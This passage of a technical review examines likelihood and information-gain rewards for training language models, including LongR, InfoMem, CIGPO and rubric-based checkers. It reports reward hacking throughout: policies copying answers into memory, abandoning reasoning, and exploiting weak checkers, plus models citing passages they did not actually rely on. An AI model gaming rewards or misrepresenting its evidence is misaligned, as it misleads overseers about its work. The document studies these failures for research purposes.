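| VeriFree | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −1.97 |
| RLPR, with a baseline of 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

VeriFree neither encourages nor discourages guessing. A log-probability reward discourages it, since the loss from a confident wrong guess is much larger than the gain from a right one. RLPR encourages it, because Yu and colleagues set negative rewards to 0, so a wrong guess earns no less reward than no guess. This effect is only a consequence of the formula, and it should be weaker for questions where a guess is rarely right.

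Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results on the same maths problems fit the first two rows. The perplexity of the correct answers was 2.2 after training on log-probabilities, 7.1 with VeriFree and 13.9 with a right-or-wrong reward. They explain that a model trained on log-probabilities learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This makes it less accurate when it samples its answers at random. It was right 34.7% of the time, compared with 41.4% for VeriFree.

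A policy that never sees the reference answer can leak only what it can guess or work out. Leakage is a bigger danger when the writer already knows the answer, as when someone explains an answer they were given.

### Corrections from research on explanations

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. They used a language model as the observer, or simulator, and compared its accuracy with and without the explanation. An explanation that restates the output would do very well on this test, so they also asked the simulator to predict the output from the explanation without the question. If it succeeded, they counted the explanation as leaking.

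Their score averages the improvement in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the mean of the two averages, so both groups count equally regardless of size. Suppose 900 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 30 points, while 100 don't leak and improve it by 2. The plain average is 27.2 points, and the adjusted score is 16.

Hase and colleagues did not treat leakage as a fault in itself. They used their simulator to estimate that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. This is a problem for any reward that punishes leakage, because good explanations usually make the answer obvious too. They also trained models to write explanations that help the simulator, with a penalty for leaking, which improved the adjusted score in some settings.

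REV, a measure from 2023, instead uses a stronger baseline, a "vacuous" explanation that merely combines the question and the answer into a statement. It measures how much V-information the real explanation adds to this baseline. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the vacuous statement contains the answer, so it may leave almost no uncertainty for a real explanation to reduce.

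RORA tries to make the evaluating model ignore the leak. A small, simple model first learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and RORA treats the words it relies on most as likely leaks. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. The evaluating model then trains on all the versions, with a penalty that favours predictions that work equally well on each. The rewritten words no longer help it predict the answer, so it has to rely on the rest of the explanation. The final score is the information gain under this model.

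Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Human facts | Human facts plus "The answer is …" | Question and answer restated | Only "The answer is …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
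| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Under plain information gain, a bare statement of the answer scores more than five times as high as the relevant facts. It scores 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of log 2 (0.693) for a balanced yes-or-no question. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the group of non-leaking explanations has no members. Only RORA ranks both sets containing the human facts above both empty ones.

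However, when Jiang and colleagues had four language models write explanations, plain information gain ranked the models in the same order as human judges did. Nobody had optimised those explanations against the measure, and reinforcement learning could easily move a policy from writing text like that to writing the simple leaks on which the measure failed.

RORA would be awkward to use as a reward because it trains its evaluator on a particular set of explanations, and a policy could later find ways to leak the answer that don't appear in that set. Retraining the evaluator throughout the policy's training would take a lot of compute.

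### InfoMem and the value of a correct answer

*InfoMem* applies information gain to models that read a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and keep a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. After the last chunk, the policy answers from the question and the memory M. The gain is

[log p(a | x, M) − log p(a | x, no memory)] / n

and the policy computes these probabilities itself. Correct answers get an outcome reward of 1. Among the correct responses in a group, the algorithm then standardises the gains, as GRPO does with rewards, and adds 0.2 times the result to each reward. Incorrect responses get 0 whatever their memory contains.

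With eight responses per question, this adjustment is at most about 0.53 in either direction when two or more are correct, so a correct response always scores higher than an incorrect one. The gain only ranks memories that led to the right answer. A lucky guess still counts as correct, but a memory no longer gets any reward for making the answer likely when the policy answers wrongly.

The researchers compared this design with two variants, one that applied the gain only to incorrect responses and one that applied it to all responses. Both improved at first but collapsed partway through training, and the accuracy of the variant that covered all responses then stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the outcome reward, only the original design kept improving, though it still used correctness to decide which responses received the gain.

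The paper attributes the falling accuracy to increasingly noisy memories from failed attempts. The formula suggests another possible cause. The gain depends on the memory and not on the final answer, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. When all eight responses are wrong, the original design produces no update, but the variants give the response with the best memory a large positive advantage, which makes its wrong answer more likely too. As accuracy falls, more groups are entirely wrong, which would make the problem worse. The only evidence is training curves, and the paper did not measure leakage, so it is hard to know which explanation is right.

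In another variant, the researchers replaced the reference answer in the formula with the question, so the policy could see the text it had to make probable. The policy soon learned to copy the question into its memory, which it rarely did under the original reward. It scored 26.2 on a long-document question-answering test, compared with 36.8 for InfoMem and 34.7 for the outcome reward alone, without a likelihood reward.

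The 2.1-point advantage over the outcome reward is modest, and it comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 512 questions. The paper also warns that a policy could over-optimise the reward by keeping whatever is strongly associated with the expected answer and dropping important qualifications.

### Information gain on the way to a wrong answer

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, rewards a 3-billion-parameter policy for choosing which documents to read before it answers. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as scorer, and the reward for reading document t is

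log p(a | x, documents 1 to t) − log p(a | x, documents 1 to t − 1)

The intermediate terms cancel when summed over all the documents, leaving the total rise in the answer's log-likelihood. The policy selects these documents but does not write them, so it can't simply insert a guess. Dou grouped 3,972 responses by outcome, using the word overlap between the policy's answer and the reference answer.

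| Outcome | Responses | Average total gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,811 | 4.06 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 |
| Badly formatted | 520 | 2.97 |

The order of the first three rows is encouraging, but wrong answers still came with about half the gain of correct ones. A gain of 2.10 nats means the reference answer became about eight times as probable. Some of this reward may be deserved, since the policy could have found one of two necessary documents, or found both and misread them. Dou also cautions that larger gains may reflect easier questions. The gain measures how much the documents improve the scorer's prediction, even if the policy fails to use them.

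CIGPO trained better than an outcome reward alone, reaching a word-overlap score of 0.518. The outcome reward reached 0.430, then collapsed to 0 as every response became badly formatted. But this doesn't show that information gain was the right thing to reward. Dou argues that the collapse happened because GRPO has nothing to learn from when every response in a group gets the same reward, and that other rewards that vary within a group might also have prevented it.

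### Subtracting the best shortcut

*Dr. Free* uses a baseline that is harder to beat than an empty context. Its policy writes questions that should require several passages to answer, and it knows the intended answer from the start. The scorer computes the answer's average log-likelihood per token with all the passages, and again with each of several shortcuts. These are no passage at all, the starting passage, the results of a single search, and each passage on its own. The gain is

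g = log-likelihood with all passages − highest log-likelihood with any shortcut

and the reward is 3 × tanh(g / 3) if g is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can't exceed 3.

Suppose the answer's log-likelihood is −5.0 without any passage, −0.3 with one particular passage and −0.1 with all of them. The gain over no passage is 4.9, and the reward would be about 2.8. The gain over the best shortcut is only 0.2, as is the reward, because that one passage is nearly enough to predict the answer. If the question itself reveals the answer, the log-likelihood is already high without any passage, so the gain disappears too.

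A judge model checked 100 of the resulting questions and found that each type of shortcut worked on 2% to 5% of them, compared with 20% to 51% of questions built from the same kind of material but rewarded for being difficult. Leaving any one type of shortcut out of the baseline lowered the average score of models trained on the questions from 0.375 to between 0.316 and 0.360.

The judge looked for the same shortcuts whose scores the reward subtracts, so these results don't rule out others. The method is also harder to apply to reasoning, where the obvious shortcut is to state the answer without any reasoning. Subtracting that shortcut's score would leave almost no reward for good reasoning. REV's vacuous explanations create the same problem.

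### Penalising a sudden fall in perplexity

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, train a 4-billion-parameter policy to rewrite questions so that other models, called solvers, can answer them more easily. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the solver answers correctly. Some solvers are smaller than the policy, so the policy could solve the problem itself and put the answer in the rewritten question.

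To discourage this, a judge model computes the reference answer's perplexity after the original question and after the rewritten one. If the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold, the policy receives a fixed penalty. The logarithm of this ratio is the information gain per token, so a fall in perplexity from 20 to 1.1 is a gain of 2.9 nats per token. InfoMem rewards the same kind of quantity because a memory, unlike a rewritten question, should contain the answer.

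Without the penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly but later declined, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The final differences were fairly small. On one set of maths problems, the smallest solver scored 61.6 with the penalty and 59.4 without it, and a 72-billion-parameter solver scored 85.4 with it and 83.8 without.

A threshold can miss a hint that lowers perplexity only moderately, and it can penalize a rewrite that helps legitimately. One of the policy's rewrites turned "the sum of all of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200" into the sum of a series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. This completes part of the solution without giving the answer, and it might make the answer much more predictable under a better scorer. The penalty would be a poor fit for ordinary reasoning, since the last step of a correct derivation should make the answer much more probable.

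### When the policy stops reasoning

Log-probability rewards can also do the opposite and train the policy to write almost nothing before the answer. On mathematical proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the average length of a Llama model's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. A Qwen model's fell from 226 to 5. Averaging the token probabilities, as RLPR does, had much the same effect. VeriFree's reward, which gives almost no signal on answers as long as these proofs, left the reasoning length almost unchanged.

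On short-answer maths problems, reasoning became shorter early in training, and then its length recovered. The researchers found that before training, shorter reasoning tended to come with a higher log-probability for the correct answer, which would explain the initial fall. They can't fully explain why the length recovered only on short answers. One possibility they suggest is that a long answer gives the model room to do the necessary work internally as it writes.

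Whether this is reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the aim is to predict good proofs, the improvement was real. The Llama model's perplexity fell exactly as far as it did with supervised training on the proofs without reasoning. The policy was its own scorer, so it wasn't exploiting another model's errors. If the aim is to teach the policy to reason, this fits the definition of reward hacking, because the reward rose while the reasoning disappeared. The cause would be a specification error, since the reward measures how probable the answer is, not how much the reasoning contributed.

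Attempts to preserve the reasoning suggest that it was unhelpful at that stage. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for very short reasoning both kept the reasoning longer, but performance got worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that earlier work with a related reward eventually beat supervised training on long answers, after about ten times as much training. The loss of reasoning may therefore be partly due to stopping training too soon.

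## Quoting a document without relying on it

Stating the reference answer does not raise LongR's contextual reward, because the scorer evaluates only quotes from the document. But a policy can quote the right passage and answer correctly even if it got the answer from somewhere else.

Suppose a policy is given a long lease and asked how much notice the tenant must give. It quotes a clause that requires 60 days and answers "60 days". The same response could come from a policy that got the answer from the clause, or from one that learned in pretraining that such leases usually require 60 days and copied the clause only because quotes earn a reward.

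One way to find out is to change 60 to 45 throughout the lease and ask again. If the policy now answers "45 days", its answer depends on the document's content. If it quotes the new clause but still answers "60 days", the quote probably had no effect on the answer. Reliance means this causal dependence, which is easy to confuse with three other properties.

| Property | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
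| Quotation | Does the document contain these words? | Search the document |
| Relevance | Does the passage bear on the question? | Compare the passage with the question |
| Support | Does the passage imply the answer? | Compare the passage with the answer |
| Reliance | Would a different passage have led to a different answer? | Change the passage and run the policy again |

A policy can also rely on a passage that doesn't support its answer. If it finds "60 days" in a clause about rent increases and gives that as the notice period, the policy has relied on the document but misread it.

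Relevance can be a poor guide to a document's effect. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studied search agents, models that look things up over several steps. The study deleted one of the ten documents a search had returned, reran the agent from that step, and attributed any change in its behaviour to the missing document. A document's usefulness when judged by itself did not predict its causal usefulness.

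Rewriting a passage tests reliance better than deleting it. Without the notice clause, a policy that learned the usual period in training will still answer "60 days", even if it relied on the clause when it was there. Changing the period in the clause makes the document conflict with what the policy learned, so the answer shows which one it used.

Even then, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the policy ignored the document. The policy might have processed "45 days" but treated it as a misprint and answered from its training instead. An answer that follows the edit is therefore stronger evidence that the policy relies on the document than an unchanged answer is that it doesn't. If the policy samples its answers at random, the tester also needs several runs on the original document for comparison.

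### What LongR pays for

LongR's format reward depends on the structure of the response. Its accuracy reward depends on the answer and the reference answer, and its contextual reward depends on the quotes, the query and the document. No term in the total reward depends on both a quote and the answer. If a response's only quote scores 0.9, it adds 0.9 to the total whichever answer follows.

The contextual reward works only if a predictable quote is a sign that the model relied on the document. Yu and colleagues justify it with the converse, that if a model "genuinely 'reads' and relies on the document", the document should make its quotes easier to predict. That may be true, but a sentence copied at random from the document is also predictable. And the predictions come from the scorer, whose input contains neither the policy's reasoning nor its answer.

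LongR gives a weight of 1 to correct formatting and 2 to a correct answer. The table below shows what four well-formatted responses to the same question might earn with these weights. The last column gives their advantages if they form one group under GRPO.

| Response | Contextual reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer from memory, with a copied quote | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.05 |
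| Correct answer read from the quoted passage | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| Correct answer without quotes | 0 | 3.0 | −0.13 |
| Wrong answer with the copied quote | 0.9 | 1.9 | −1.57 |

Training reinforces the remembered answer most. Its 0.3 advantage comes from the choice of quotes and would vanish if both responses quoted the same passage. But a policy that works from the document may need plain sentences as well as distinctive ones. If it uses one quote worth 0.9 and another worth 0.3, its average is 0.6. A policy that already knows the answer can quote only the 0.9 passage.

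The outcome reward prevents quotes from making up for a wrong answer. Since the contextual reward can't exceed 1, a wrong answer earns at most 2, compared with 3 for a correct answer without quotes. The outcome reward also favours reading whenever memory is unreliable. Suppose the policy is right 30% of the time from memory and 80% when it reads. With the contextual rewards above, reading earns 1 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 3.2 on average, and answering from memory earns 1 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.5.

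If memory is right 90% of the time and reading 95%, remembering earns 3.7 and reading 3.5. Reading earns more in this example only if it is more accurate by over 15 percentage points. The outcome reward therefore favors memory over reading on questions that the policy can already answer. The resulting errors might not appear until later, when someone gives the policy a lease with an unusual notice period. An exact scorer would not fix this, because the error is in the reward's specification.

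How often a model could answer from memory depends on the questions. *LastingBench* (2025) tested models on three sets of questions that normally require several passages, without providing the passages. Qwen3-8B still gave the exact reference answer to 28% of the questions in HotpotQA, 27% in 2WikiMQA and 7% in MuSiQue, though some of these may have been lucky guesses. LongR's larger policy started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the training questions it could answer without the documents.

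### The case for LongR

LongR's benchmark results are good evidence that its policies use documents at least some of the time. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy before reinforcement learning, after training on the format and accuracy rewards alone, and after training with LongR.

| Benchmark | Before | Format and accuracy rewards | LongR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 26.64 | 32.84 | 36.23 |
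| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 44.25 | 55.02 | 71.98 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 48.03 | 54.87 | 61.48 |
| InfiniteBench | 46.68 | 48.11 | 50.20 |

The 4-billion-parameter policy also improved on all four. Trained with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, CISPO and GSPO, the larger policy scored 34.99 and 35.39 on LongBench v2. Both scores are well above where it started, but Yu and colleagues did not run either algorithm without the contextual reward for comparison.

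Memory can't explain much of this. *LongBench v2* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that most models scored between 25% and 30% without the documents, and guessing would give 25%. Two models of about the same size as LongR's larger policy scored 25.8% and 26.2%. Newer models may remember more, but 36.23 is well above those figures.

RULER provides stronger evidence because many of its tasks use invented material. In one of them, variable tracking, a model must follow a chain of assignments hidden in a long text. At 64,000 tokens, LongR raised the larger policy's score on this task from 58.52 to 86.64. The answers exist only in the prompt, so the policy must have used the prompt to find them.

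A policy can rely on a document without relying on the passages it quotes, because the whole document is in its input and it can use one passage while quoting another. Doing well on invented material shows only that the policy uses the document when it has to, not that it does so when it already knows the answer.

LongR scored 36.23 on LongBench v2, compared with 31.81 for the control policy, which had the same quotation prompt but no contextual reward. The instruction to quote might improve answers without any reward for quoting, but it doesn't explain this difference by itself, because both policies received it. LongR was ahead on every subset. The difference was largest on the longest documents, at 39.12 compared with 29.63, although that subset has only 108 questions.

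The control rules out the prompt as the source of the gain. The most natural explanation for the remaining 4.42 points is that the policy relies on better evidence that it finds. But those points are equivalent to only about 22 of the benchmark's 503 questions, and the control answered the equivalent of 160 correctly. Even if every additional correct answer depended on a quote, the comparison would not show how the policy reached the others.

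Yu and colleagues also looked for signs of careless copying on RULER's needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which hide one fact in unrelated text, with contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. LongR's reasoning was on average about as long as that of the policy trained without the contextual reward, and slightly shorter in contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. For the larger policy, they also counted distractors, meaning quotes of anything other than the hidden fact, and found nearly the same number with and without the contextual reward.

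The similar lengths are evidence against a policy that pads its reasoning with long extracts, and the similar distractor counts are evidence against one that quotes whatever it finds. But a policy that remembers an answer and copies one relevant sentence would pass both checks, because it adds perhaps thirty tokens and no distractors. The tasks are also poorly suited to detecting such a policy, because it can't remember facts that were invented for the test.

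In none of these experiments did researchers change a fact in a document and ask the same question again. In the closest test, Yu and colleagues switched the query and found that the quote the scorer rated highest switched with it. That test concerns relevance and does not involve the policy's answers.

### Citations that match the answer but did not produce it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program puts retrieved passages in a model's prompt and the model cites them in its answer. Studies of RAG show whether models cite evidence they didn't use, and whether rewarding correct answers stops them. The systems studied were not trained on LongR's reward, so their error rates are not estimates for LongR.

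Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports the answer. If the model answered from what it learned in training and looked for a matching passage afterwards, which they call post-rationalisation, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

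They also give two conditions that faithful citations should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from different evidence or from memory. Adding irrelevant material should not change which document the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same.

Their experiment tested the condition about irrelevant material. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from each answer into a different passage and ran the model again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

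Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reproduced this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the copied phrase. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. Khan and Bhuyan then inserted four words from that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

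The control mattered most for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. After the change, the model cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere in the new answer, but it had cited all of them before, so this rate doesn't show that the copied phrase led to the citations. When only citations on the matching sentence are counted, the copied phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% may be too high for the same reason.

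For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, since removing the phrase restores the original prompt. Khan and Bhuyan used these passages to compare the base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers and, for R-Search, also steps of the search. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the citation moved to the altered passage.

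| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent clearly improved on the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. These results are expected if the rewards give no credit for honest citations, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. Every model also received the same five passages, so the agents couldn't search as they had in training.

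These results also call for caution because the experiment changes a passage but measures the citation, not the answer. The model may have used the Heath Ledger article to answer and then chosen its citation carelessly. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more innocent explanation, which is that the altered summary does contain words from the answer and the prompt instructs the model to answer from the passages.

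van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that decides whether to cite. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal activations from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop. The decision seemed to depend heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important influences.

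The researchers also restored more than 90% of missing citations by amplifying the relevant components by 20%, with negligible effect on the correctness of the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, at least for short factual questions in this one model. They didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may still overlap.

LongR's quotes appear in the reasoning before the final answer, whereas these systems place a citation marker after a statement the model has already written. This may help LongR because the policy can still use a quote after copying it, but the reward is the same whether or not it does.

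### Editing the facts

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use the test most similar to the lease test. They take a number, usually a year, that appears in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages, and ask the question again. They count the claim as coming from the passages if the model reports the new value, and from memory if it repeats the old one. They discard most cases where the answer contains both values or neither.

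The experiment covered five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with 800 factual questions for each. Among claims with a clear result, the share that came from memory generally rose with size in the Qwen models, from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama had the highest share, 15.7%, about twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The models cited sources for remembered claims about as often as for claims from the passages. The four largest cited a source for 89% to 100% of their remembered claims. One model wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited text gave the year as 1866.

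The size of the edit has a large effect on the results, as these rates of remembered claims show.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the smallest edits give the fairest estimate. Even with these edits, the 14-billion-parameter model often reported both the edited value and the true one, and objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because the model reported the edited value.

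Incomplete edits can also inflate the rates. An earlier version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" after the passage had changed. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In LongR's long documents, the same fact might also appear in a heading, a table or a later summary.

Abbas and colleagues tried to identify remembered claims by checking whether a passage supports the answer. The four models they used, which were trained to judge whether one text implies another, did little better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a support check finds nothing wrong. That explanation fits ordinary documents, but their edits had removed the remembered value from the passages, so a good checker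 should have detected the contradiction. Weak checkers must therefore explain part of the poor results.

They had more success comparing the model's token probabilities with and without the passages, but this measured what the model knew more than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it still followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. So a policy that could answer from memory will often use the document anyway, which is encouraging for LongR. It is unclear whether that remains true after training with a reward that is equally high for answering from memory and for using the document.

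The same kind of edit would test LongR directly. The important result would be a response that quotes the new value but answers with the old one. Comparing LongR's policy with the control that has the same quotation prompt would show whether the contextual reward changes how often this happens. To separate reliance on the quote from reliance on the rest of the document, a tester could change the value only in the policy's quote and let the policy continue from there. This version would be harder to interpret because the policy might detect the mismatch.

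### Rewarding the use of evidence

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward computed by intervening on the policy's attention. After each search, the agent writes some reasoning and perhaps another search query. The training program computes the log-likelihood of this text under the policy twice, once normally and once with attention to the latest search results blocked. The difference, averaged over tokens, is a reward for using the evidence. It is close to zero if the agent would have written the same text without those results.

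LongR measures how much a document helps a separate scorer predict a quote. The reward Guo and colleagues tested measures how much the search results affect what the policy itself writes next, so reasoning entirely from memory should earn little. They compared it with an outcome reward in a 7-billion-parameter agent. F1 in the table measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Reward | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
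|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Evidence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

An agent trained on the outcome reward alone seldom used supporting evidence, and one trained on the evidence reward alone responded to useful and useless material alike. Combining the two rewards gave better results on every measure. Guo and colleagues also compared their method with IGPO, which rewards progress towards the correct answer. Using a language model as judge, they found that reasoning based on prior knowledge became more common during training with IGPO and less common with their method, even among correct answers.

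However, copying can earn this reward too. Suppose the agent copies 30 of its next 100 tokens from a search result, and each gains 3 nats from access to that result, while the other 70 are unaffected. The average gain is 0.9 nats per token, although the agent's own reasoning did not depend on the evidence. The reward also covers the reasoning and search queries but not the final answer, so it is better evidence of reliance than LongR's contextual reward, but not a direct test.

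Another option is to edit the training documents and change the reference answers to match. In the payoff example, the remembered answer would be wrong and earn 1.9 with its copied quote, while the answer read from the passage would still earn 3.6. Most of this difference would come from the outcome reward, so the contextual reward could stay as it is.

This method requires facts that someone can change consistently. Abbas and colleagues found a suitable number in roughly 70% of answers to their main set of questions, but in only 16.5% of answers to questions that call for long explanations. Training on altered documents might also make a policy rely too heavily on documents. When Abbas and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B an edited passage, it answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

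## Whether a larger or updated scorer prevents exploitation

One possible explanation for most of these failures is that the scorer is too small. A model with 4 billion parameters would make mistakes that a larger one wouldn't, and the policy would learn to exploit them during training. If so, the remedy would be a larger scorer, or one that keeps learning as the policy changes.

In the earlier example with 10,000 equally good passages and β = 0.25, an error of 3 nats on one passage gave it 94% of the ideal policy's probability. Halving the error to 1.5 nats would cut its share to about 4%, because a passage's weight in the policy grows exponentially with the error. A modest gain in accuracy could therefore prevent a lot of exploitation, as long as it reduces the worst errors and not just the typical ones.

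### LongR with three scorers

Yu and colleagues trained both LongR policies with frozen Qwen3 scorers of three sizes, keeping everything else the same. The table shows overall scores on LongBench v2.

| Scorer | 8B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 34.59 | 35.09 |
| 4B | 36.23 | 35.44 |
| 32B | 36.83 | 36.08 |

Scores rise with scorer size in both columns. If size made no difference, this order would appear in both by chance only about one time in 36, so there is probably a small real trend. But the individual gaps are too small to trust. Changing only the decoding seed gave one trained 8B policy's scores a standard deviation of 1.04, so the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Moving from the 4B to the 32B scorer added only 0.60 for one policy and 0.64 for the other. The largest single step, from the 1.7B to the 4B scorer, added 1.64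 points, which is barely more than that standard deviation of 1.5.

Scores on the benchmark's subsets don't follow the order. On short documents, the 8B policy did best with the smallest scorer, at 43.33 compared with 38.75 with each of the other scorers. The 4B policy also did best with the smallest scorer on the longest documents.

Most of the benefit came from having the contextual reward at all. With the 1.7B scorer, the 8B policy already scored 2.78 points above the control with the same quotation prompt. Keeping the 4B scorer and clipping the reward at −1 gave 36.98, slightly more than using a scorer eight times the size.

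*DRT* (2026) reports similar saturation for judge models that grade steps of multimodal reasoning, such as reasoning about text and images together. Policies trained with Qwen3 judges of 14 billion parameters or more all came within a point of the accuracy reached with a 235-billion-parameter judge. But the policies' reasoning generally got shorter as the judge got larger, so judge size still affected their behaviour after accuracy had almost stopped improving.

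### Why accuracy after 200 steps is a poor test

Benchmark accuracy measures whether a scorer was useful up to a given point in training. Exploitability is how far the reward can rise without a matching rise in quality, and this may become clear only with more training. Two scorers could produce equally good policies at step 200, even if one of those policies is about to collapse.

LongR's training lasted 200 steps, half with documents of up to 16,000 tokens and half with documents of up to 32,000. It compares the scorers on accuracy and training time, but not on how the contextual reward grew under each one. LongBench v2 grades only the final answer, and the reward of 2.0 for correct answers could have kept accuracy up while the quotes got worse. All three scorers also belong to the same model family, so they may share weaknesses that comparing them can't reveal.

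An accurate reward model can fail suddenly. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that judges maths answers against a reference. Its accuracy on a test of such judgements was 89.42%, compared with 84.23% for a model with 9 billion parameters. But when they froze it and used it to train a policy of the same size, the policy's average accuracy fell from 54.93% to 38.91%. Rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, just as accuracy on one of the test sets collapsed, so a check at step 100 would probably have missed the problem.

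### A weak checker and a strong one

The best evidence that weak scorers are to blame for exploitation comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts to mention. A checker decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

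The weak checker was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak checker agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong checker agreed with it on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

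Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the checker's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| New medical credits that the panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New science credits that the panel rejected | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
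| Best HealthBench score | 0.2925 at step 200 | 0.3190 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.2773 | 0.316 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak checker lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain while its training reward kept rising. A measure based on the policy's own log-probabilities also stopped improving partway through training.

Training seems to have widened the gap between the checkers. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak checker wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one, and more than three times as many science criteria. During training, it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits, though these were defined slightly differently. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak checker about as much. Each configuration had only one training run, but the gap between the checkers is large.

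Even so, roughly a fifth of the strong checker's new credits were wrong. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistakes, in almost the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required content implicit, or covered roughly the right topic without making the required point.

The rubrics were also flawed. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong checker to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

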